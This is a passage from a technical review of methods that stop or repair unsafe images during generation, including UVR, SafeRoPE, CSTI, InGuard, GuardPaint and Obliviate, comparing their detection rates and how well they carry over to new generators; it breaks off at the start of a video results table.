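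Run time is a smaller concern. Generating an image in Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 3.99 seconds with AEGIS, 3.11 seconds without it, and 4.43 seconds with SAFREE.

### Restricting what reaches the unsafe part of the picture

Controls that work on text can miss unsafe content in image editing, because the user also supplies a reference picture, which can be harmful even when the instruction is harmless. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes UVR, a method for both image generation and editing that checks the output image for unsafe content, regardless of its source.

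They began by measuring how much attention passes between text, reference picture and output in FLUX.1-dev and its editing version, FLUX.1-Kontext, and averaged the results over ten prompts. In ordinary generation, the text has most of its influence in the first three steps, after which the image tokens mainly attend to each other. In editing, the reference picture remains the main influence for most of the run.

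They also found that dual-stream blocks mostly pass information within the text or within the image, while single-stream blocks carry much of the information that moves between the two. Uni-AdaVD doesn't edit the single-stream blocks, which may be one reason it needs such a high strength on FLUX. It can still affect them indirectly, because the text tokens that reach them have already passed through edited layers.

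UVR requires examples of unsafe image patches as they appear inside the network. The researchers generate two unsafe pictures, use a segmentation model to mark the unsafe areas and store the attention outputs for those patches, 29 in all. During generation, UVR compares each patch of the new picture with these *anchors* and marks it as unsafe if the average match exceeds a threshold. It discards isolated patches and slightly enlarges the remaining region. For a marked patch $i$, the attention output becomes

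$$O_i = (1 - \alpha_t)\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(\lambda_{ij}\,a_{ij}\big)V_j + \alpha_t\,\varepsilon$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention score between patch $i$ and token $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The factor $\lambda_{ij}$ is below 1 for text and reference tokens, to weaken their influence, and above 1 for patches of the output outside the unsafe region. The noise applies only in the early steps and destroys part of what the patch already contains. One detail of the formula is questionable. Multiplying a score by a factor below 1 weakens it only if the score is positive; a negative score moves up towards zero and gains influence.

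On 854 sexual prompts from I2P, UVR cut the number of unsafe images from 207 to 40. In editing tests with unsafe reference pictures, it cut the number from 175 to 46, while SLD, the next best method, left 69. On an adversarial set of 1,039 prompts, the number fell from 449 to 97 in generation and from 402 to 151 in editing. The paper's headline "erase rate" of 91% for generation is the share of safe images on the adversarial set, and the share was already 57% for unprotected FLUX. UVR reduced the number of unsafe images in that test by 78%, which is still a good result.

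In generation, most of the reduction in unsafe images comes from the noise. On the adversarial set, 43.2% of images from unprotected FLUX were unsafe, compared with 39.4% for the method without noise and 9.3% for the full method. In editing, Yang and colleagues found that weakening the attention scores mattered more. They also tried intervening at every step, which left only 0.8% of images unsafe and barely changed the CLIP score, from 31.32 to 31.30. But for weapons, the same change lowered the CLIP score from 30.92 to 30.02.

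UVR doesn't depend on the text encoder, which is an advantage if the next generator uses a language model. But its anchors are internal vectors of one network, so a different network would need new anchors and a new threshold for each concept. This takes little work with two pictures per concept, and using eight instead lowered the unsafe share only from 9.3% to 8.9%. The tests covered only the FLUX family, so it is unclear whether the procedure works as well on other models. An image takes 21 seconds with UVR if it is safe and 25 if it is not, compared with 19 for plain FLUX.

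### SafeRoPE

Transformers need some way to represent the order of tokens. FLUX uses *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the match is

$$(R_m q)^T(R_n k) = q^T R_{n-m}\,k$$

so it depends only on the distance between them. FLUX gives every text token position zero, which means no rotation. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *SafeRoPE*, noticed that assigning random positions to the text tokens left most simple, harmless prompts intact but disrupted nudity, violence and some artistic styles. (The two lead authors are the same as for UVR.) Random rotations can also spoil complicated harmless prompts, so they trained specific ones.

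SafeRoPE collects the queries and keys that unsafe words produce in each head and finds the few directions that account for most of them. If $P$ is the projection onto these directions, the risk score of a query is the share of its squared length that lies among them:

$$r = \frac{\lVert Pq\rVert^2}{\lVert q\rVert^2}$$

The method changes only the attention heads in which high risk scores $r$ are much more common for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. In each of these heads, it rotates the unsafe part of the vector by an angle that grows with $r$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, let the first two of three coordinates be the unsafe directions, and suppose training has set the full rotation to 90 degrees. The query $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ has a risk score of 0.36, so its unsafe part rotates by $0.36 \times 90 = 32.4$ degrees and the query becomes about $(0.51, 0.32, 0.8)$. Its risk score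 is still 0.36, but it no longer matches the same keys.

This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that editing text keys does little to remove a concept. Both can be right, because Zhou and colleagues applied an untrained rule to the keys, whereas SafeRoPE trains its rotations to change FLUX's predictions as much as possible on unsafe prompts and as little as possible on ordinary captions.

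That training makes SafeRoPE the least portable of these methods. Yang and colleagues moved the rotations learned on FLUX.1-dev directly to FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version, and report that the rotations generalise across FLUX variants. Both versions are distilled from the same larger model, so their queries and keys probably have similar meanings. For a generator with a different origin, one would have to find new unsafe directions, select heads again and repeat the training. The final rotation formula doesn't contain the token's position, so in principle it could be used in a network without RoPE. However, the evidence that rotation affects unsafe concepts more than others comes from FLUX.

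### No common ranking

None of the four papers tests any of the other three methods, and results for a shared competitor, EraseAnything, vary too much to help rank them. Zhou and colleagues found that EraseAnything reduced nudity detections on FLUX from 460 to 126, while their own method reduced them to 146. In the UVR tests, EraseAnything reduced unsafe images on I2P from 207 to 86, about half as good as UVR. In *AEGIS*, it had no effect on I2P, at 37.31% against 37.00% for the unprotected model. The prompts and detector settings differ, and the researchers may also have trained EraseAnything differently.

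### Transcoders

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* removes concepts with transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. If some of these features correspond to an unwanted concept, a developer can suppress them and leave the others alone. This could suit newer generators because it requires only a layer to imitate, not a U-Net or a particular text encoder. But each transcoder learns the behaviour of one layer in one network, so the developer would have to train new transcoders on each new generator's activations and identify the unsafe features again. That would likely take much more data and computing than AEGIS, which uses 120 prompts per concept, because a transcoder has to learn everything the layer does before anyone can pick out the part to remove.

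## Can unsafe images be caught while they are being generated?

A service can examine an image partway through generation, then either stop a run that looks unsafe or repair the image and let the run continue. A check on the prompt runs before there is any image to examine, and a check on the finished image can stop an unsafe one only after the service has generated all of it.

### What a half-finished image contains

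The latent itself is hard to judge, because for much of the run it is mostly noise. But the generator's prediction at each step implies an estimate of the finished image, which Safe Denoiser and STG also use. *InGuard*, by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, writes this *one-step clean estimate* for flow matching as

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

where $x_t$ is the latent and $v$ the predicted velocity. Time $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean latent, the reverse of the convention in earlier sections, so the velocity is now the clean value minus the noise.

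Suppose that in one coordinate the noise is −0.6 and the clean value is 1.0. At $t = 0.25$, the latent is −0.2 and the velocity is 1.6, so the estimate is $-0.2 + 0.75 \times 1.6 = 1.0$, which matches the clean value. In a real run, many clean images are still possible at that stage, and the network predicts something like their average. If the network predicted 1.2 instead of 1.6, the estimate would be 0.7. The same error at $t = 0.9$ would shift the estimate by only 0.04, so the estimate tends to improve as the run goes on.

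The calculation uses a velocity that the generator has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute. In an example from Z-Image-Turbo, a fast generator that takes nine steps, the decoded estimate shows a recognisable scene at the third and fourth steps, while the latent is still visibly noisy.

Classifier-free guidance offers another signal. It runs the network on the same latent with and without the prompt, and Li and colleagues subtract the activations inside one run from those inside the other:

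$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

Here $H_t^{p}$ is the output of a chosen block with the prompt, and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ is its output without the prompt. Both runs start from the same noise, so much of the noise's effect should cancel, leaving mainly the prompt's contribution to the image.

### How CSTI decides whether to stop a run

CSTI, short for Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception, records this difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 of a 50-step run. It reduces each channel $j$ of the chosen block to two numbers, the mean and the root mean square over all $n$ positions in the image:

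$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u D_{j,u}, \qquad \rho_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_u D_{j,u}^2}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant under the root for numerical stability. A channel that is 2 in one half of the picture and −2 in the other has a mean of 0 but a root mean square of 2, so the mean alone can't distinguish it from a channel that is 0 everywhere. In tests across all the generators, the detection rate was 85.9% with the mean alone, 82.6% with the root mean square alone, and 94.5% with both.

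A block with 1,000 channels yields 6,000 numbers over the three steps. CSTI compresses these to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most between examples. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, turns the 128 numbers into a risk score. Li and colleagues fit a separate classifier for each generator and concept on the 144 unsafe and 256 harmless examples mentioned earlier, none of which were adversarial prompts. More complex classifiers did no better on average.

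To set the threshold, they compare a new score $s$ with the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ of 200 other harmless prompts:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

CSTI stops the run if this value is at most 0.075, which means no more than 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored at least as high. If future harmless requests resemble those 200, the expected false positive rate is at most 7.5%.

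The measured false positive rate averaged 4.2%, but versions of CSTI that used only step 5, 10 or 15 had rates of 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%, even though the same guarantee should have covered them. The 200 prompts were probably not representative enough of the harmless prompts in the test, so a developer should measure the rate on real traffic instead of relying on the formula.

### Detection on five generators

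Other detectors use different signals from the unfinished image. IGD, proposed in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, classifies the noise that the generator predicts. Wukong passes early U-Net features through a small decoder that reuses the generator's cross-attention weights. FlowGuard uses a linear formula to turn the latent into a rough picture, then runs an image classifier on it. Li and colleagues compared CSTI with IGD and Wukong, among others, but not with FlowGuard.

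The detection rates below are averages over six sets of nudity prompts and two sets of violence prompts, with the two concepts weighted equally. Each method's threshold allows a false positive rate of 5%. The last column shows how much time CSTI saves on a run it stops.

| Generator | NSFW Text Classifier | IGD | Wukong | CSTI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 24.95% | 90.80% | 84.18% | 94.86% | 71% |
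| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24.95% | 87.05% | 86.88% | 94.76% | 70% |
| SDXL | 24.95% | 83.81% | 80.03% | 94.75% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 24.95% | 75.92% | 77.56% | 92.39% | 61% |
| Z-Image | 24.95% | 79.76% | 76.19% | 95.75% | 62% |

CSTI had the highest detection rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and prompt set. Its lowest rate was 78%, on MMA-Diffusion prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. CSTI's averages varied little across generators, whereas IGD and Wukong did worse on the two transformers than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li and colleagues had to adapt some of the competing methods to new architectures themselves, which may explain part of that decline.

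For this comparison, they set the thresholds on the same 300 harmless prompts they used to measure false positives. This is fair to all the methods, but a deployed detector would not have this advantage.

A more important qualification is that Li and colleagues count every flagged prompt from an unsafe collection as a successful detection, whether or not its picture would have been unsafe. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, about two thirds of I2P's sexual prompts led to safe pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A high detection rate can therefore include many runs that would have produced safe pictures. The figures show that CSTI recognises unsafe requests very well, but they don't measure how well it predicts whether a picture will be unsafe.

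### How much early stopping saves

A run stopped after step 15 skips 70% of the steps. This saves close to 70% of the time on the three U-Net models and less on the two transformers, probably because the transformers spend more time on work before the first step, such as encoding the prompt. Stopping also avoids decoding the latent, which cut peak memory on SDXL from 18.5 to 7.1 GiB but made no difference on the transformers.

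Checking early saves computing time only on the runs it stops. Suppose again that 1% of requests are unsafe. With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, CSTI would stop about 5.9% of all runs and reduce total computing time by about 4%. Five in six of the stopped runs would be harmless. Unless unsafe requests are common, saving computing time is a weak reason on its own to check early.

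Deciding earlier would save more computation but make the detector less reliable. At step 5 alone, CSTI caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. Even step 15 may be too early for prompts like those in the VSA set used in *AEGIS*, which start to resemble explicit prompts only in the middle steps. Li and colleagues did not include that set in their tests.

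CSTI also requires a generator that runs both with and without the prompt. With a guidance-distilled generator, the developer would have to add a run without the prompt at each of the three checkpoints. With a generator that needs only eight steps, the developer would have to choose new checkpoints and refit the detector.

### Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones

Li and colleagues tested the detectors for false positives on 1,600 harmless prompts from OVERT, which are harder than ordinary captions because they are written to lie close to unsafe concepts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.27% of them, compared with 15.78% for IGD, 20.38% for Wukong and 38.43% for the NSFW Text Classifier. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CSTI flagged 8.25%. DAG, a detector based on cross-attention maps, flagged slightly fewer, at 8.11%, but it caught only 60% of unsafe prompts on that generator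 in the main test.

Li and colleagues adapted CSTI and the other trainable detectors with 200 prompts from OVERT before testing them. The results therefore show that a developer can reduce these mistakes with a modest number of similar examples, but they don't show that CSTI would avoid them without adaptation. The OVERT test also measured only false positives, so it cannot rule out that an adapted detector flags fewer harmless prompts because it has become less sensitive in general.

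### InGuard, a sequence of three checks

CSTI can only stop a run or let it finish. *InGuard* combines refusal with an attempt to make the picture safe, and uses a detector on the one-step estimate as a backup.

The first part is a small network that averages the text encoder's vectors, grades the prompt for sexual content and gore from 0 to 5, and checks for five protected cartoon characters, such as SpongeBob. Because it uses vectors that the generator needs anyway, it has only 6 to 16 million parameters, compared with 282 million for mE5, the better of two separate text classifiers tested. It was also more accurate, at 93.0% to 93.8% for grading sexual content, against 90.7% for mE5.

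InGuard refuses prompts with the highest grades and sends harmless ones to the generator unchanged. For those in between, it alters the encoded prompt with a method called SAGE. SAGE finds unsafe tokens with SAFREE's leave-one-out test, in which $r_i$ is a token's distance $d_i$ divided by the average for the other tokens. Instead of replacing a token's vector completely once $r_i$ exceeds $1 + \alpha$, it blends the original vector $p_i$ with its projected version $\hat{p}_i$:

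$$\tilde{p}_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat{p}_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{r_i - (1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right)$$

A token exactly at the threshold gets an equal mixture of the two. The width $\tau$ of the transition can differ above and below the threshold.

SAGE also reverses the order of SAFREE's two projections. It first projects the vector into the prompt's own space and then removes the unsafe directions, so no later projection can bring them back. In the earlier two-dimensional example, SAFREE turned $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0.384, 0.512)$. The reversed order gives $(0, 0.8)$, which has no unsafe part.

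On prompts that the grading network flagged, SAGE made 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE. SAGE did better on all five generators and interfered with fewer harmless requests.

The latent detector, an image classifier with 89 million parameters, has to catch the rest. It examines the one-step estimate at or just before the halfway point of the run. Its F1 score was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of a similar classifier on the finished image. Stopping there avoids 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps, although the Alibaba team did not measure the time saved.

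### What InGuard's safety rate means

*InGuard* compares the whole system with a conventional pair of checks, mE5 for the prompt and a classifier for the finished image. The test set, RevGen, contains 10,000 prompts derived from real pictures, and these produce pornographic images more often than the prompts in most older sets. A request counts as "disturbed" if its prompt and the image generated without protection were both harmless, but the system blocked the request or changed the image's meaning.

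| Generator | Safe, unprotected | Safe, outer checks | Safe, InGuard | Disturbed, outer checks | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

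The safety rate counts a refusal as a safe result, so a system that refused every request would score 100%. InGuard's advantage is that it interferes with fewer harmless requests at about the same level of safety. Some of that advantage probably comes from the settings, because the outer text classifier refuses prompts graded 3 or higher for sexual content, while InGuard refuses them only at grade 5. An outer system that rewrote prompts in the middle grades, as VALOR does, would be a closer comparison.

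The figures also leave out some of the interference. InGuard's grading network flagged between 35% and 47% of the requests that produced safe pictures without protection, about as many as mE5 did. Most of these requests don't count as disturbed because annotators had labelled the prompts as risky. A prompt is a poor predictor of whether the picture will be safe, and access to the generator's own text vectors evidently does not solve that problem.

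### What has to be retrained for a new generator

The Alibaba team calls InGuard "architecturally agnostic", which is true of its design but not of its trained parts. With each new text encoder, the developer has to train the grading network on that encoder's vectors, encode SAGE's 34 unsafe terms again and choose SAGE's strength for each kind of content.

The refusal thresholds differ between generators too. InGuard refuses gore from grade 5 on Z-Image-Turbo but from grade 2 on Qwen-Image-2512 and InternVL-U. SAGE would also start repairing gore at grade 2, so on those two generators a gory prompt always leads to a refusal instead of a repaired picture.

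The latent detector takes the most work. Its first layer must match the number of channels in the generator's latent, and those channels represent different things in different latent formats. The Alibaba team first trains the detector to imitate an ordinary image classifier on photographs converted into the new format. This stage takes little compute because each photograph needs only one pass through the generator's encoder, and a developer could probably reuse the resulting detector for another generator with the same latent format.

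The team then trains it to recognise unsafe content in latents from the generator's own runs. Producing each example took between 5 and 28 seconds on an Nvidia H20 graphics card, so the 50,000 examples in the largest training set would take between three and 16 days on a single card. Training on 5,000 examples instead of 50,000 lowered the F1 score on Z-Image-Turbo from 92.9% to 90.2%, so a developer short of time could start with a tenth of the data and lose fairly little. Even with the smaller set, InGuard takes far more computing to prepare than CSTI, which needs 600 prompts per concept.

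Alibaba's researchers leave extending the method to unseen generators for future work. Their results on five generators show that the method can be repeated, but not that a detector trained on one generator works on another.

### GuardPaint: repairing part of the picture

*GuardPaint* replaces the unsafe region of an image and lets the generator continue, whereas stopping the run would leave the user with no image. At selected steps, it decodes the latent into pixels and passes them to an *auditor*, a network trained on 82,000 images to recognise nudity and violence and mark where they are. An inpainting model, which fills in a masked part of a picture, then generates five possible repairs.

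The auditor scores each proposal $i$ for safety ($S_i$), image quality ($P_i$), agreement with the prompt ($F_i$) and confidence that the unsafe content has gone ($B_i$). With $S_0$ for the safety of the unrepaired picture, the value of a repair is

$$u_i = \max(0,\; S_i - S_0 - 0.01)\cdot \mathbf{1}[P_i \ge \tau_P]\cdot \mathbf{1}[F_i \ge \tau_F]\cdot B_i$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the repair meets the threshold and 0 if it does not. If the unrepaired picture has a safety score of 0.30, a repair with a safety score of 0.90, a confidence of 0.8 and acceptable quality has a value of $0.59 \times 0.8 = 0.472$. A safer repair that no longer fits the prompt has a value of 0. GuardPaint uses the repair with the highest value. If every value is 0, it keeps the original picture, even though the auditor has flagged it as unsafe. A service that used GuardPaint would therefore still need a check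 on the finished image.

The auditor and the inpainting model, a retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, work on ordinary pixels, so they stay the same for every generator. The code that puts the repair back into the latent depends on the generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, GuardPaint adjusts the vector for the empty prompt until the generator reproduces the repair, then blends the result into the masked region. For flow-matching models, it encodes the repaired image as a clean latent and adds noise to match the current step. Near the end of the run, it blends in the clean latent directly.

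GuardPaint reports a lower attack success rate on every generator and prompt set tested, including two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. These are some of the results:

| Generator | Test set | Unprotected | With GuardPaint | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% | 25% |
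| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% | 43% |

The improvement is large on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and much smaller on the other models. The paper describes the SDXL result as "near zero", but three quarters of the prompts that succeeded without GuardPaint still succeeded with it. The researchers took the figures for the unprotected models from an earlier benchmark instead of measuring them again, so a small difference in settings could account for some of the weaker results. There is good evidence that GuardPaint can be attached to several architectures, but only weak evidence that it protects the newer ones.

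The auditor is one likely reason some unsafe pictures remain. It found only 78% of the test images that contained nudity. It also always marks the riskiest 15% of the picture, however large the unsafe region is. GuardPaint can widen this mask, but a figure that fills half the picture may still be only partly covered. On flow-matching models, the generator sometimes partly overrides an early repair and leaves a blurred patch.

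Repair is slow as well. On an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, each repaired step takes 7 to 8 seconds on the U-Net models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. The recommended setting audits the last two steps, so a picture that needs repair at both could take about 15 extra seconds on the U-Net models or 40 on FLUX.1-dev. A harmless picture needs only the decoding and a quick pass through the auditor.

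GuardPaint reports that coherent structure appears only after 70% to 80% of the run, so it starts late. Yet InGuard's detector works well at about the halfway point, probably because it uses the one-step estimate, while GuardPaint decodes the noisy latent. Giving GuardPaint's auditor that estimate might allow earlier repairs, but the generator would then have more steps to undo them.

### SafeCtrl: suppressing a concept in one region

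Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, avoid a separate inpainting model by changing the cross-attention output in the unsafe region. Small trained modules run beside the U-Net's attention layers. One of them compares the image features with a set of learned vectors for unsafe concepts and produces a map $M$, with values near 1 where the picture looks unsafe. Another has its own key and value matrices, which turn the user's prompt into a safer attention output $Z'$. SafeCtrl blends this with the ordinary output $Z$:

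$$Z_{\text{new}} = (1 - M)\,Z + M\,Z'$$

The rest of the picture keeps its normal attention output. To train the detection module, Zhang and colleagues need about ten images per concept with the relevant region marked. They train the suppression module on unmarked pairs of safe and unsafe images, which are much easier to collect.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SafeCtrl lowered the number of NudeNet detections on I2P from 586 to 55. MACE, the next best method in the comparison, left 111. The CLIP score on the same prompts hardly changed, from 31.65 to 31.54. Applying the suppression to the whole picture reduced detections slightly further, to 48, but lowered the CLIP score to 30.53 and raised FID from 12.14 to 20.69. Restricting the change to one region therefore preserves much more of the picture but leaves slightly more detections.

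SafeCtrl, like GuardPaint, can locate unsafe content only late in generation. Its maps of that content were inaccurate until roughly the last fifth of the run, which is when it applies most of the suppression. Zhang and colleagues measured the maps' accuracy partly on cars, horses and faces, because no large set of unsafe images with marked regions exists.

The SafeCtrl researchers tested it only on Stable Diffusion 2.1. To use it with another U-Net, a developer would have to retrain both modules, since they depend on the network's features. FLUX has no separate cross-attention output to blend, so SafeCtrl would need a new design for it. Yang and colleagues' UVR, which weakens attention to the text in unsafe patches, shows that suppression limited to one region can work in a network like FLUX.

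## Do the methods extend to token-by-token image generators, video and language models?

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, which makes it possible to stop or repair a half-finished image. But a token-by-token generator has typically finished the top half of the picture halfway through its run and not yet started the bottom half.

Such a generator builds pictures from a *codebook*, a fixed vocabulary of small visual patterns. Liquid, one of these models, represents a picture as 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codebook entries. Emu3-Gen uses 4,096 tokens and 32,768 entries. The probability of a whole token sequence $x$ for a prompt $c$ is a product of single choices:

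$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k} p(x_k \mid x_{<k}, c)$$

where $x_{<k}$ stands for the tokens already chosen. For each position, the network computes a *logit*, or score, for every codebook entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampler draws one entry. Rules written for noise or velocity therefore have nothing to correct. However, these samplers also use classifier-free guidance, which they apply to the logits, and a safety rule can act there.

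### Steering the next token without training

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, moved negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) to logits. With a negative prompt $c_S$, the guided logits are

$$\tilde{z} = z(x_{<k}, c_S) + s_g\big[z(x_{<k}, c_p) - z(x_{<k}, c_S)\big]$$

This is the diffusion formula with logits in place of noise, so it is a clear case of *same rule, new hooks*.

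SLD needed more changes. A token-by-token generator draws the top of the picture first, so SLD's warm-up, which applies no correction, would leave that part unprotected. Momentum carries corrections over from earlier steps, which does not suit a generator that produces a new token at each step. Shakibania and colleagues therefore dropped both the warm-up and momentum. They also tried more than 100 combinations of settings before choosing a threshold of 1 and a scale of 3, compared with 0.01 and 1,000 in SLD's medium setting for diffusion.

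SLD's threshold may be a poor fit for logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change which entries fall below the threshold. The result may therefore depend partly on an offset between two predictions that has no effect on the picture.

### Obliviate

Shakibania and colleagues' own method, Obliviate, adapts ESD, which trains a model to steer away from a concept. A frozen copy of the generator supplies the target logits for position $k$:

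$$z_{\text{target}} = z(x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\big[z(x_{<k}, c) - z(x_{<k}, \varnothing)\big]$$

Suppose the codebook had only two entries, "skin" and "cloth". With the prompt "nudity" the logits are 2 and 0, which gives skin a probability of 88%. Without a prompt both logits are 1, so skin's probability is 50%. At $\eta = 2$ the target logits are −1 and 3, so the edited model learns to choose skin about 2% of the time.

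The predictions with and without the prompt need to use the same prefix $x_{<k}$. If the frozen model generates a separate picture for each, position 500 may fall on a shoulder in one and on the sky in the other. The difference between the predictions then reflects every difference between the pictures. When Shakibania and colleagues trained Liquid with separate prefixes to forget the Coca-Cola logo, its images broke down well before the logo disappeared. ESD avoids this problem in diffusion models by making both predictions from the same noisy latent. Obliviate does the equivalent by generating one picture for the unwanted concept and using its tokens as the prefix for both predictions.

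Obliviate also trains on every position of that picture at once. Updating one position at a time had erased nothing after 40 training steps, while training on the full sequence showed results within 20. The loss compares whole probability distributions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{target}}^{(k)} \,\|\, p_\theta^{(k)}\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the edited model's probabilities are from the target. Training the model to pick the single best token instead erased nudity almost as well but raised Liquid's FID from 15.4 to 23.2. Many codebook entries look nearly alike, so insisting on one of them changes the model more than necessary.

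The table gives the share of pictures in which NudeNet found exposed intimate body parts.

| Generator | Test set | Unprotected | Negative prompt | SLD, adapted | Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Ring-A-Bell | 91.58% | 35.79% | 58.95% | 3.15% |
| Liquid | I2P | 17.83% | 7.73% | 6.66% | 5.26% |
| Emu3-Gen | Ring-A-Bell | 82.10% | 24.21% | 48.43% | 11.57% |
| Emu3-Gen | I2P | 7.73% | 3.43% | 2.58% | 1.18% |
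| Janus-Pro | Ring-A-Bell | 55.79% | 18.95% | 22.10% | 1.05% |
| Janus-Pro | I2P | 14.39% | 10.74% | 20.31% | 5.15% |

Negative prompts cut nudity on the adversarial prompts by 61% to 71% with no training. The adapted SLD was less reliable and made Janus-Pro worse on I2P. Obliviate did best in every row. On another set, T2I-RiskyPrompt, it barely beat the negative prompt on Janus-Pro, at 18.11% against 18.47%. It also preserved image quality far better than EAR, an earlier erasure method for these models. EAR raised Janus-Pro's FID from 12.4 to 31.6, while Obliviate left it at 12.3.

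Obliviate was much less effective against gore. The share of bloody or otherwise disturbing pictures fell from 88% to 39% on Liquid but only from 95% to 78% on Janus-Pro. Erasing several concepts at once is also a problem. When Shakibania and colleagues combined separately trained adapters for five kinds of object on Janus-Pro, the objects still appeared in 48% of the pictures.

The wording of the concept also matters greatly. On Emu3-Gen, a list of related terms left nudity in an average of 4.8% of pictures, compared with 27.8% for the single word "nudity". For Coca-Cola, the shorter wording worked better. "Coca-Cola logo" left the brand in 4% of pictures, while a detailed description of the lettering left it in 91%.

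Obliviate trains low-rank adapters (small matrices added to the existing weights) in most layers of each generator. The erasure strength for nudity was 1 on Emu3-Gen, 2 on Liquid and 10 on Janus-Pro, and the number of training steps ranged from 30 to 1,000. Obliviate therefore counts as *same recipe, refitted*. It is a borderline case of a model-agnostic control because it retrains the generator.

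### Changing the visual vocabulary

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) edits the codebook instead. Each entry has a vector that the generator takes as input when it continues the picture. The method removes unsafe directions from these vectors, much as SAFREE removes them from the encoded prompt.

It applies to multimodal models that can both draw and interpret pictures. The model generates images, judges which are unsafe and rewrites the prompts that led to them, so nobody has to label any data. For each pair of unsafe and safe prompts, the researchers subtract the safe picture's token vectors from the unsafe picture's. They average these differences over all pairs and find the few directions that account for most of the result. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions and $W$ as the codebook, the edit is, in simplified notation,

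$$W' = W(I - \lambda P)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

This edit affects every picture, because the patterns that make up a nude body also appear in faces and hands. On harmless captions, the CLIP score fell from 30.5 to 26.1. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the codebook on safe pictures, allowing only changes at right angles to the unsafe directions, which raised the score to 30.2. They then repeated the cycle with more pairs. For sexual content, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 12.8% to 6.6% after one round and to 4.1% after three, and further rounds brought no clear gain. A single round with all 300 pairs reached 4.7%, so most of the improvement after the first round came from the added pairs rather than from repeating the cycle.

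The table gives the share of I2P pictures that automatic classifiers judged unsafe.

| Generator | Sexual, before | Sexual, after | Violence, before | Violence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | 12% | 4% | 39% | 21% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 9% | 5% | 32% | 18% |
| VILA-U | 11% | 3% | 34% | 16% |
| Emu3 | 13% | 5% | 38% | 22% |
| LlamaGen | 14% | 6% | 40% | 24% |
| OmniMamba | 13% | 4% | 40% | 21% |

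The improvement is consistent across six models, but roughly half of the violent pictures remain. The method also relies on the model to identify unsafe pictures, so any it misses never enter the training data. Like Obliviate, the procedure is *same recipe, refitted*. It trains far fewer parameters than Obliviate, but the codebook is part of the generator, so this method is also a borderline case for this report.

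A developer who wants to avoid training could try editing the prompt's value vectors, as Zhou and colleagues did with Switti-AR. Switti-AR has cross-attention, whereas Liquid processes the prompt and picture as one sequence with the same weights, like the single-stream blocks of FLUX that Uni-AdaVD does not edit. In Liquid, however, the prompt comes before the picture and each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the prompt's vectors contain no information from the picture. This may make the edit easier to define in Liquid than in those blocks, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this kind of model.

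### Video

Text-to-video generators are mostly diffusion models, so it is clear where to apply controls on the prompt, the attention layers and the sampler. Zhou and colleagues compared their method, Uni-AdaVD, with SAFREE and with VideoEraser, a concept-erasure method designed for video. They used prompts from SafeSora on the two generators that Yoon and colleagues chose for SAFREE. The table gives the share of videos judged unsafe.

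| Generator | Method | Animal abuse | Racism | Sexual | Terrorism | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroScope | None | 47.0% | 52.2% | 21.4% | 76.0% | 48.1% |
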